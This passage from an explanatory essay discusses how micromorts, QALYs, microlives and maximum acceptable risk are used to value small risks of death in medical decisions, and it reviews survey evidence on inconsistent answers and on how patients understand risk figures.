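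The average is so high because each value is a payment divided by an accepted risk, so small risks produce very large values. Suppose two people would each pay £6,000 to avoid an illness, but one would accept a 6.5 percent risk of death to escape it and the other only a 0.1 percent risk. Their implied values are £92,000 and £6 million, which average about £3 million. Mistakes do not average out, because someone who says 0.1 percent when they mean 0.2 adds £3 million to the total, while an error of the same size at 6.5 percent hardly changes it.

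People did find these questions easier to engage with. Only about 1 percent of the parents refused to pay anything to avoid an injury to themselves, whereas 61 percent had refused when asked about a 1-in-1,000 risk of death.

Balmford and colleagues then checked whether the length of the chain matters, with 996 parents from across Britain. They described an illness with severe stomach pains, diarrhoea and vomiting for two or three days every fortnight. It would last either for a year or for the rest of the person's life. The one-link chain went from money to the permanent illness and then to death:

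value = m_P/π_P

where m_P is the payment to avoid the permanent illness and π_P is the risk of death that the parent would run to escape it. The two-link chain began with the payment m_T to avoid the temporary illness, and used an extra gamble, in which the parent accepted a risk π_T of the permanent illness to escape the temporary one:

value = (m_T/π_T)/π_P.

If a person's answers are consistent and the payments are small, m_T/π_T equals m_P and both chains give the same value. The median parent would pay £3,600 to avoid a year of illness and would accept a 7.5 percent risk of lifelong illness to avoid it. Those answers imply a payment of £48,000 (£3,600/0.075) to avoid lifelong illness, but the median payment was £6,000.

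The table shows the median values from each chain, in pounds per micromort.

| Whose life | One link | Two links |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's | £0.22 | £3.69 |
| The child's | £2.53 | £519 |

Adding a link multiplied the price of the parent's life by 17 and that of the child's life by about 200. The averages cannot be interpreted. Even after Balmford and colleagues removed the highest and lowest 5 percent, the average for a parent was £1.7 billion with one link and £333 trillion with two.

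Limited wealth accounts for only a small part of the gap. If Howard's simplified man gave the parents' median answers to both gambles, his two-link value would be 1.6 times his one-link value.

Balmford and colleagues think that people count the same concern more than once. A parent who is especially worried about a child will pay more to prevent the illness and accept less risk in each gamble, so multiplying the answers counts that worry repeatedly. Because the adults' own values also rose, the researchers conclude that people do this with their own health too. Overweighting probabilities would have the same effect, since each gamble would yield too small a risk and each division would make the result larger.

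The payments were also flawed because they depended partly on which amount people saw first. Interviewers shuffled a pack of cards with amounts from £60 to £6 million and asked about each in turn. When the amount on the first card was ten times as high, the final payment was about twice as high.

This test was harsher than the original method because it used ordinary standard gambles, in which one option is certain. It doesn't prove that every chain fails by the same amount. But Heckerman's magic pill is also an ordinary standard gamble, so the result applies to his method at least as directly as to Carthy and colleagues' method.

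### The dispute over the British figure

The argument over the original survey was bitter. Carthy and colleagues had interviewed 167 people, and several British departments still relied on the results when two engineers, Philip Thomas and Geoffrey Vaughan, argued that the survey's own data showed its method to be invalid. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2015) defended the method on behalf of the original team in *Response to 'Testing the validity of the "value of a prevented fatality"'*, and Thomas and Vaughan (2015) replied in the same journal with *Testing the validity of the "value of a prevented fatality"*.

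The dispute was partly about removing extreme answers. According to Balmford and colleagues, the original team noted that keeping a single high value would have raised the average to more than seven times the median. That is a good reason to remove it if the respondent made a mistake, but it also suggests how much the official figure could depend on one of 167 respondents. The defenders could also appeal to the principle that a person's payment to avoid a serious illness *should* equal the amount implied by their answers about a milder one. Balmford and colleagues quote this principle as the basis for their own test.

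Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, describe the official value as discredited and promote an alternative, the J-value. It compares the cost of a safety measure with the most that it would be reasonable to spend, given the gain in life expectancy and the income that people give up to pay for it. It uses economic and actuarial data, which they call "fully objective", instead of surveys. Howard would have objected to not asking the people at risk what they want.

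They also quote Jonathan Wolff and a colleague, Orr, on the original method: "if it were possible to validate the chained method, it would not be necessary." Checking a chained value would require reliable direct answers about money and small risks of death, and chaining is used because people can't give them. Researchers can still compare chains of different lengths, as Balmford and colleagues did, since a mismatch shows that something is wrong, but agreement between the chains would not show that the value is right.

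### Prescribing choices or predicting answers

A decision analyst can accept all this evidence and still use the method. Howard's equations are for working out what a person should do if they want their choices to be consistent, and people's inconsistent answers don't make the equations wrong, just as mistakes in sums don't make arithmetic wrong. On this view, the surveys show why people need help. Someone who would pay £14 to remove a 100-in-1,000 risk but £6 to remove a 1-in-10 risk has no good reason for the difference, because the risks are equal, and would probably be glad to have it pointed out.

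Hammitt similarly distinguishes the preferences people reveal in choices and surveys from the normative preferences that represent their actual interests. He wants to judge policies by the normative ones. He suggests checking whether people's answers depend on what should matter, such as the size of a risk, and not on what shouldn't, such as whether the risk is stated out of 10 or out of 1,000.

This is a sound defence of the equations, but their inputs come from answers like these, whether an analyst asks for the price of a micromort directly or infers a person's risk tolerance for Howard's model. Requiring consistency rules out some combinations of answers but doesn't determine which of the rest is right. If a person's answers imply both $20 and $280 per micromort, they must change at least one answer to be consistent, but they could keep either price.

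An analyst can reduce the problem by asking the questions people answer best. Nathwani's payment to avoid antibiotics for certain is probably more reliable than a payment to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of needing them. Writing every risk in the same form at least avoids the effect of changing denominators. The analyst could also correct answers for known habits, such as by recording 36 percent when a patient says 20. If the weighting curve described that patient, this would bring the gamble closer to what the patient would want on reflection, but the curve is an average from experiments with money.

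People may give more consistent answers when they can discuss and revise them. When Nathwani assigned values to diseases he had already ranked, he saw that the values clashed with his ranking and changed the ranking. Respondents to an internet survey about pills had no such opportunity, and a single follow-up question might have led them to change some of their strangest answers. Their poor answers therefore cast less doubt on values from a long interview with one patient than on a national average.

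The interview could also create consistent preferences that the patient didn't have before. If the first number someone hears can double their final answer, two careful analysts who start from different amounts might lead the same patient to two different but coherent sets of preferences. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to high or low starting amounts, having the analysts resolve every contradiction, and comparing the final prices. If the prices still differed, more consistency checks would not help the patient choose between them.

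Until then, the practical safeguard is to check whether a decision changes across the range of plausible answers. The case for the fuller version of Pathfinder is fairly robust. If Nathwani's price had been $4 per micromort instead of $20, the average saving of 324 micromorts would have been worth about $1,300 a patient, still enough to recover the cost of the 40 extra hours of work after 13 cases. The decision about the daily pill is much less settled. A healthy person offered a drug with a benefit worth 2,000 micromorts should take it if taking the pill is as bad as 160 micromorts, the figure implied by the payments at $9 per micromort, but refuse it if the pill is as bad as 9,000, the figure from the gamble.

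## Probability of death compared with years of life

Health economists usually measure what a treatment achieves in years of life, not in probabilities of death. The researchers in Singapore who subtracted a hundredth of a year for every year on a daily pill were using their standard unit, the quality-adjusted life-year or QALY. Each year of life gets a weight *q* for the health in it, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as death, and the analyst adds up the weights:

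QALYs = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T

Ten years at a quality weight of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. A patient who follows the QALY rule chooses the treatment with the highest expected number of QALYs.

One common way to find a weight is the time trade-off, the kind of question Howard used for his disability weight *f*. Interviewers usually ask about ten years in poor health rather than the rest of a person's life. If the person considers seven healthy years as good as those ten, the weight is 0.7.

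QALY analysts treat the weighted years as the utility. Living with a disability for the rest of one's life is then worth *q* times a healthy life, so its death-equivalent is 1 − *q*. Howard instead combines the weighted years with money and applies his curved utility. The same weight *q* can therefore give very different death-equivalents.

| Weight | Death-equivalent by QALYs | Death-equivalent for Howard's base-case man |
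|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100,000 micromorts | 36,000 micromorts |
| 0.7 | 300,000 | 160,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 380,000 |
| 0.3 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| 0.1 | 900,000 | 960,000 |

A patient with a quality weight of 0.9 who follows the QALY rule should accept any operation that kills fewer than 1 in 10 patients and cures the rest. Howard's man would refuse such an operation if it killed more than about 1 in 28.

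The gap exists because the QALY rule values a gamble by the average number of healthy years it offers. Someone who follows the rule is indifferent between 20 more healthy years for certain and a coin toss between 40 healthy years and immediate death. Howard's man would take the certain 20 years, and most people probably would too.

### When the death happens

A micromort is the same probability of death at every age, but younger people lose more life per micromort because they have more years left. Howard's 25-year-old, who expects to live 46.2 more years, loses an average of 24 minutes of life per micromort, while an 85-year-old with six years left loses about three. Removing 1,000 micromorts from the older person's risk saves about two days of life on average, while removing only 400 from the younger person's saves almost a week.

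A health service that wants to buy as much healthy life as possible would help the 25-year-old first, and defenders of the QALY regard this as the purpose of the unit. Howard's method can help one patient choose between treatments, but it can't determine which of two patients a hospital should treat, because each person's death-equivalents compare an outcome with that person's own death.

The years lost also depend on when in a patient's life the death occurs. Radiotherapy for Hodgkin's disease can cause a second cancer decades later. If a man of 25 would otherwise live 46 more years, he loses 16 years if a second cancer kills him in 30 years, about a third of what he would lose by dying today. Adding the risk of that cancer death to the risk of dying in treatment, both in micromorts, would therefore give the later death about three times the weight it has under the QALY rule.

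Smith and Keeney give an example in which the right choice depends on when the risks occur. Jack, their young professor, is now 41, and his doctors have found a brain aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. Surgery would remove the danger but has a 3 percent chance of killing him and a 7 percent chance of leaving him with a disability that permanently halves the quality of his health. Without surgery, the aneurysm causes no harm until he is 60, when it has a 10 percent chance of killing him and a 10 percent chance of causing the same disability.

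Jack can expect 34.17 QALYs if all goes well and 17.09 if surgery disables him. He can expect 26.09 if the aneurysm disables him at 60, and 17.85 if it kills him then. The expected totals are

surgery: 0.90 × 34.17 + 0.07 × 17.09 + 0.03 × 0 = 31.95 QALYs

waiting: 0.80 × 34.17 + 0.10 × 26.09 + 0.10 × 17.85 = 31.73 QALYs

so surgery is better by 0.22 QALYs, or about 11 weeks of healthy life.

Now give Jack the preferences of Howard's base-case man. With rough survival rates for a man of 41, Howard's formulas make death at 60 about 35 percent as bad as immediate death. The disability is about 37 percent as bad if it begins now and 8 percent as bad if it begins at 60. The two options then have death-equivalents of

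surgery: 30,000 + 0.07 × 370,000 ≈ 56,000 micromorts

waiting: 0.10 × 350,000 + 0.10 × 80,000 ≈ 43,000 micromorts

and Jack should wait.

| Measure of harm, in micromorts | Surgery | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death from surgery or the aneurysm | 30,000 | up to 100,000 |
| Death-equivalent by QALYs | 65,000 | 71,000 |
| Death-equivalent with Howard's base-case preferences | 56,000 | 43,000 |

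The first row is a poor guide because it ignores disability and counts a death at 60 the same as a death today. The other two rows differ because they assume different preferences for Jack. Under the QALY rule, a year at 75 is worth as much to him as a year at 45. With Howard's preferences, he cares most about avoiding immediate death and will accept more risk later to do so.

QALY analysts can also favor waiting if they discount Jack's future health, and a rate of 3 percent a year would be enough. Many people argue that analysts should discount future health at the same rate as future costs. An analyst who reports only that surgery gains 0.22 QALYs has therefore already chosen how much weight to give Jack's later years.

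### Adding money to life-years

The QALY formula has no place for what treatment costs the patient. Smith and Keeney added one by multiplying the health weight in each year by a utility for that year's spending:

U = q₀u₀(c₀) + q₁u₁(c₁) + … + q_Tu_T(c_T)

Here c_t is what the person spends in year *t*. The two parts multiply because a person needs some health to enjoy money and some money to enjoy health. With Jack's preferences, the utility of spending *c* dollars in a year is

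u(c) = 1 − exp(1 − c/10,000)

A healthy year with $40,000 to spend counts as 0.95 of a year, and one with $20,000 counts as 0.63. A year with $10,000 counts as zero. If money were unlimited, every *u* would be 1 and the total would be the ordinary QALY score.

At 30, before the aneurysm, Jack expects 44.15 QALYs, which come to 42.18 of these adjusted years once his limited means are taken into account. He should trade money for adjusted years at about $196,000 each. Multiplying the two gives $8.26 million, or $8.26 per micromort, the figure he used when deciding about his knee. In this model, the price of a micromort today is therefore a millionth of the value of all the adjusted years a person expects to live.

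For the aneurysm, Smith and Keeney assume that Jack has failed to get tenure, so he is poorer than he had hoped. The disability would cost him $5,000 a year and, if it followed surgery, would end his chance of promotion. Surgery scores 29.76 adjusted years, against 29.54 for waiting. He should be willing to pay up to $35,141 for the operation and up to $234,657 for a hypothetical risk-free cure.

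Waiting leaves Jack with less money for his old age even if the aneurysm never ruptures, because he might die at 60 and so spends more before then. With the same health and the same promotion, he ends up with 31.99 adjusted years after waiting and 32.07 after successful surgery, so 19 years of uncertainty reduce his total by about a month.

The model also treats age differently from Howard's. At 57, Jack expects fewer than half as many QALYs as he did at 30, but the average price he would put on a micromort is slightly higher, at $8.43. That average includes futures in which his career has gone well. Getting tenure alone would raise his price at 40 to $16.70, compared with $5.02 if he were refused.

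Such large changes are also a reason to treat the results with caution. If Jack's risk tolerance were $5,000 a year instead of $10,000, an adjusted year would be worth $1.64 million to him, and at $20,000 it would be worth about $90,000. Smith and Keeney recommend careful questioning, with checks for consistency, and testing how much the answer depends on each input. They suggest that a result in dollars could strengthen a patient's resolve: someone who learns that a diet is worth $50,000 to them may stick to it, while someone who learns that it is worth $500 may decide to keep eating hamburgers. The model is most useful for a major personal decision that affects health, income and length of life together, and takes far too much work to justify using it for a course of antibiotics.

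### Microlives

The risk of eating hamburgers is hard to measure in micromorts because no single hamburger kills anyone. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, proposed the microlife for lasting risks like this. *Using speed of ageing and “microlives”* (Spiegelhalter, 2012) defines it as half an hour of life expectancy. A million microlives make about 57 years, roughly the length of an adult life.

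His example is a daily portion of red meat, which one study associated with a 13 percent higher risk of death in any year. If that increase applies to British men from the age of 35, their life expectancy falls by about a year, from 80 to 79. A year lost over 45 years is about a week per year, or half an hour per day, so each daily portion corresponds to a loss of one microlife.

By the same method, a person loses about one microlife by smoking two cigarettes or being 5 kilograms overweight for a day, and gains about two from 20 minutes of moderate exercise. A man who smokes 15 to 24 cigarettes a day has about 2.17 times the usual yearly risk of death and loses 7.7 years of life. This is close to Howard's calculation that a man loses 7.8 years if his risk of death is twice as high in every year.

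For moderate risks, the conversion is almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If a habit multiplies a man's yearly risk of death by *r*, where *r* lies between about 0.75 and 1.3, he loses roughly

10.9 × ln(r)

microlives a day. For women the multiplier is 9.3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so people can add the microlives of several habits if the habits multiply risk independently. Spiegelhalter cites a study in which this was nearly true: the separate effects of smoking, alcohol, inactivity and poor diet multiplied to 3.99, and people with all four habits had 4.04 times the risk.

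Converting between the two units requires the person's life expectancy. If someone has *L* years left, then on average

microlives lost = micromorts × L/57

A general anaesthetic carries a risk of 10 micromorts. For Howard's 25-year-old, with 46.2 years left, that equals 10 × 46.2/57, or about 8 microlives, the same as smoking 16 cigarettes. For an 85-year-old with six years left, it equals about one microlife, or two cigarettes.

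The two losses are equal only on average. Nearly all patients who have the anaesthetic lose no time, but a few lose decades. The risk ends when the patient wakes up, whereas Spiegelhalter's smoker keeps losing time. Someone with Howard's preferences would care about the difference, because they would rather lose a little time from the end of their life than risk losing all their remaining years.

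Microlives can also help compare the benefit of a daily pill with people's dislike of taking it. Spiegelhalter associates taking a statin with a gain of one microlife, or 30 minutes, a day. The Singapore researchers' weight of 0.990 for a healthy person on a daily pill is equivalent to losing 1 percent of each day, or about 14 minutes. On these figures, dislike of the pill would cancel nearly half the benefit.

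Spiegelhalter argues that the microlife makes distant effects feel immediate. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day uses up 10 microlives each day, as if ageing 29 hours in every 24. This may impress people who are not troubled by losing a year or two of life, such as the novelist Kingsley Amis, who saw little point in giving up pleasures for extra time in a seaside nursing home.

He acknowledges that microlives are averages over many people and whole lifetimes, so they can't show what one burger does to one person. He also notes that they are based on differences between groups, which the habit may not have caused, and that they ignore quality of life. In 2012 he wrote that researchers would still have to measure any effect of microlives on behaviour.

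Describing a benefit as extra time may even make it less attractive. I.M. Matters (2008) reports a study by Dr Halvorsen and colleagues, who described a heart drug to patients in different ways. When told that it prevented a heart attack in 1 of every 13 patients, 93 percent agreed to take it, compared with 69 percent when told that it postponed heart attacks by two months for everyone. A patient may imagine being the 1 in 13, but can't hope for more than two months if everyone gets the same delay. The study compared descriptions of a benefit, so it doesn't show how patients would respond to half an hour lost each day.

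### The largest risk a patient would accept

To judge whether a new treatment is worth its dangers, researchers often estimate the maximum acceptable risk, the highest chance of death or serious harm that patients would accept for a stated benefit. This measure uses neither life-years nor money. If the benefit is a complete cure and the harm is immediate death, it equals the death-equivalent that Heckerman found with the magic pill. Most studies concern smaller benefits, such as a delay before a disease returns.

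Researchers usually measure the maximum acceptable risk by offering each patient a series of choices between two imaginary treatments that differ in benefit, risk and convenience. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature affects the choices. If the benefit adds *b* to a treatment's appeal and each percentage point of risk subtracts *r*, the maximum acceptable risk is *b*/*r* percentage points.

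In the study of multiple myeloma described earlier, some patients would accept up to an 8 percent risk of death for two more years before a relapse. Such an answer can be checked using QALYs. A patient who expects 10 more QALYs would lose 0.8 QALYs on average by taking an 8 percent risk of immediate death. By the QALY rule, the choice makes sense if two years without a relapse are worth at least 0.8 QALYs, through longer life, better health or both. That is plausible if a relapse would require harsh treatment, but an answer of 40 percent would suggest that the patient had misunderstood the question or did not follow the rule.

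Patients' answers depend on whether they understand the risks in the survey. *Using Separate Single-Outcome Risk Presentations Instead of Integrated Multioutcome Formats Improves Comprehension* (2024), a randomised study of 2,242 American adults, supports showing each outcome's risk separately instead of combining them in one display.

Regulators accept evidence of patients' preferences. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration approved an implanted device for obesity after considering a survey it had sponsored, in which some patients were willing to accept the device's risks for the expected weight loss. In its 2016 guidance, the agency invited device makers to submit such evidence but did not require it. Its 2024 draft guidance covers the use of this evidence throughout a device's life, from design to monitoring after sale.

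The measure suits regulators because it shows whether an informed group of patients would want a treatment that others would refuse. It is also useful in treating individual patients. Johannsson (2026), in *Are we risk aware or risk averse?*, describes a woman with an abdominal cyst that caused constant pain and left her reliant on her daughter. An assessment clinic had turned her down for surgery because of her other illnesses. Doctors can estimate her chance of dying in the operation, but only she can say what chance she would accept to end the pain. Someone who considers their present life half as good as a healthy one might reasonably accept a risk that a surgeon would find alarming.

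### What patients make of micromorts

Anaesthetists have been among the most enthusiastic users of the micromort. Irwin and Kong (2014), in *Quantifying and communicating peri-operative risk*, call it easy to understand and compare. They compare the 10 micromorts of a general anaesthetic with one skydive or 60 miles on a motorcycle. The mathematics magazine *Plus* also recommends the unit because it turns tiny fractions into whole numbers.

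The comparison with a skydive is accurate for the anaesthetic but could mislead a patient about the operation. Irwin and Kong cite British figures for 2000 in which 1 in 177 patients died within 30 days of planned surgery (about 5,600 micromorts) and 1 in 34 within 30 days of emergency surgery (about 29,000). Western News reports a review that found 34 deaths per million from anaesthesia in the 1990s and 2000s, compared with 1,176 per million from any cause within 48 hours of surgery. A doctor who quotes a number of micromorts has to say which deaths it includes and over what period.

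The figures are also averages. The Royal College of Anaesthetists tells patients in *Risks associated with general anaesthesia* that its numbers mostly come from people of healthy weight who had routine surgery and no specific health conditions. A frail patient's risk may be many times higher.

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether patients understand the unit. In a closely related study, *Estimating everyday risk*, Keage and Loetscher (2018) asked 284 people to place 20 activities on a line from very low to very high risk of death. Participants put riskier activities further along but greatly underestimated the differences. On average, they judged a general anaesthetic to be four times as risky as walking 27 miles, when it is ten times as risky. They judged climbing Everest to be about nine times as risky as the walk, when it is 12,000 times as risky.

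The Everest figure partly reflects the method, since an 800-pixel line is too short to show a 12,000-fold difference. The participants also never saw a risk in micromorts, so although the results show that many people need help to compare risks, they don't show whether "10 micromorts" would help.

The micromort's main appeal is that it allows comparisons with familiar dangers, but experts disagree about whether these help. *Achieving good‐quality consent*, a review of research and case law, recommends comparisons such as the risk of a road accident because patients find rare events hard to picture. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, interviewed members of the British public and found less enthusiasm. Seven out of eight thought a comparison with seasonal flu was useful, but five out of six found the risk of accidental injury irrelevant.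 These numbers are tiny, but the objection is reasonable, since people skydive for fun and have operations because they are ill.

Freeman and colleagues also ran surveys with 5,520 people, and recommend giving risks mainly as percentages, with the number of people out of 10,000 for balance. This works less well for anaesthesia, where a risk of ten micromorts is 0.001 percent, or a tenth of a person in 10,000. They set out to test risks from 100 to 200,000 micromorts, so their advice may not apply to the very small risks for which Howard invented the unit.

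Micromorts have the advantage of a fixed denominator, which the consent review also recommends. According to Pighin (2023), people tend to perceive a risk as higher when they read it as "1 in 27" than as "37 in 1,000". Measuring every risk in millionths avoids that distortion, though the findings of Pinto-Prades and colleagues suggest large numbers of micromorts may alarm patients.

The Royal College of Anaesthetists (2019) avoids unfamiliar units by comparing risks with groups of people. A very common side effect, which happens to more than 1 in 10 patients, is like one person in a family. An uncommon one is like one person in a village, and a rare one, such as a severe allergic reaction, is like one person in a small town. These comparisons are easy to remember, but each covers a tenfold range, so they are too imprecise to calculate whether a treatment is worth its risks.

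Some patients don't want numbers. In *Defining reasonable patient standard and preference for shared decision making among patients*, a survey of anaesthesia patients in Singapore, 35 percent wanted both a description of the risks and a percentage, 33 percent wanted only a description, 18 percent wanted only a percentage, and 14 percent did not want to hear about the risks at all. A doctor could still use micromorts to work out which option fits a patient's preferences, then explain the result in ordinary words.

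Patients who want numbers may also need to know what the numbers refer to. *Acceptability among patients of a risk graphic designed to facilitate shared decision* reports interviews about a chart of the risks of hernia surgery. One participant wanted to know what happens to the 12.3 percent of patients with complications. Another asked, "Is it deadly? Is it uncomfortable." Without those answers, patients can't say what risk of death they would accept, or how much they would pay, to avoid a complication.
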